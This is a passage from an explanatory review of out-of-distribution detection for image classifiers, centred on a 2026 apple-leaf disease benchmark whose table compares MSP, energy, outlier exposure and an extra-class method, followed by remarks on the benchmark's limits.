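Most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs and may not apply well to specialised images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides benchmarks for medical imaging, on which FPR95 ranges from under 10% to almost 97%. This range doesn't show whether the scores that lead on ImageNet also lead on medical images, but it is a good reason not to assume they do.

In May 2026, Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested several methods on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, labels each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The last three methods in the table also used 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies.

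| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy with training on outliers | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

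The low figures for the MSP need some caution because Shah's text gives an AUROC of 58% on flowers, while the table gives 41.5%. Reversing the sign of the score would turn one into roughly the other. The MSP did poorly either way, and energy hardly differed from it. ImageNet includes several kinds of car, so seeing cars in pre-training evidently didn't help these two scores distinguish cars from leaves.

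The features held more information than the output. With the ordinary network, the feature distance to the five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost as high as outlier exposure (OE). Replacing the softmax with separate outputs, which lets the network give every class a low probability at once, did nearly as well. Neither method used outliers.

Some familiar patterns held on the leaves, such as the benefit of real outliers, but the usual division into near and far broke down. Shah expected cars to be easy to detect and flowers hard, but they were about equally difficult for most methods. The extra class did far better than OE with the same outlier images, although Shah treats its result as an upper bound because the method assumes labelled outliers from the start.

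The main table compares only two post-hoc scores, so it can't show whether OpenOOD's ranking of ASH, ViM and the others would hold in an orchard. The test also lacks the unknown a grower might worry about most, a leaf with a new disease. Shah kept only the five most common single-label classes from the original dataset. The rarer classes would have been closer to that case than cars or flowers.
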